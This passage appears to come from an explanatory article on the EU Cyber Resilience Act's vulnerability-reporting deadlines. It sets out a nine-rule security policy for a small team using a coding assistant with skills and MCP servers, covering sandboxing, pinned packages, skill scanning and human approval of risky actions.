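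Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Act, including its due diligence rule, applies in general from 11 December 2027 under Article 71, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024). The duty to report under Article 14 has applied since 11 September 2026, and the rules for organisations that assess products have applied since June 2026.

Article 14 requires a manufacturer to report "any actively exploited vulnerability contained in the product" once it becomes aware of it. That wording covers flaws in packages, in the company's own code and in code that a model wrote. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents. Vulnerability reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The article requires the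 manufacturer to notify only those two bodies, although *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), which quotes the article, calls this a public report.

The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available, or within a month for a severe incident. Small companies must also meet the 24-hour deadline, but authorities can't fine them for missing it. According to Brombach, problems confined to a company's internal systems matter only if they could compromise products in use. A flaw in an assistant's private library would therefore matter if the library's code ended up in the product, or if an attacker could use the flaw to tamper with a release.

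### A policy for a small team

Suppose five people sell an invoicing app in the EU. They use a coding assistant with a few skills and MCP servers, and none of them is a security specialist. They could adopt these rules:

1. **Run the assistant and its local MCP servers in a sandbox with only the current project's files and a short list of network addresses.** This comes first because it limits the damage from attacks that every other rule misses.
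2. **Give the assistant credentials that expire within a day and can propose changes but not release them.** A stolen key then does less harm, even if nobody remembers to cancel it.
3. **Use a lock file for the app, and start every MCP server from a locked set of packages.** The LiteLLM malware reached the FutureSearch engineer through an unlocked server.
4. **Wait three days before adopting a new release, unless it fixes a known vulnerability in something the team uses.** Most malicious releases disappear sooner than that. For an urgent fix, someone should first confirm that the maintainers have announced it. The team should check for updates weekly, because a lock file also preserves old flaws.
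5. **Use packages the project already has, let the assistant write small helpers, and have a person approve any new package.** This adds few new suppliers, and a person can notice an invented or misspelled name that an attacker has registered. Cryptography and code that reads untrusted files should still come from established libraries.
6. **Scan each new skill together with the skills already installed, then keep a copy of the approved version.** Scanning takes little time and can find dangerous combinations. The team should scan again after any change, and make sure its assistant includes the fix for Plugin4Shell so that it checks pinned versions properly.
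7. **Require approval for sending data to new recipients, spending money, deleting files outside the project and publishing, but not for routine work in the sandbox.** A skill can misuse permissions that it needs for its job, so a person has to check the actions that are hardest to undo. With fewer prompts, people are more likely to read each one.
8. **Don't let the assistant save a function until the team needs it a second time and someone has reviewed it.** Most one-off code isn't worth auditing. Each saved function should have a record like the one above, and the team should delete functions that it no longer uses, so that the library stays small enough to review.
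9. **Keep an inventory of what goes into each release, and choose one person and a deputy to handle security reports.** The team has 24 hours to send an early warning if attackers exploit a flaw in the app. It will need most of that time to find out what happened, so it should already know which components it shipped and who will send the warning.
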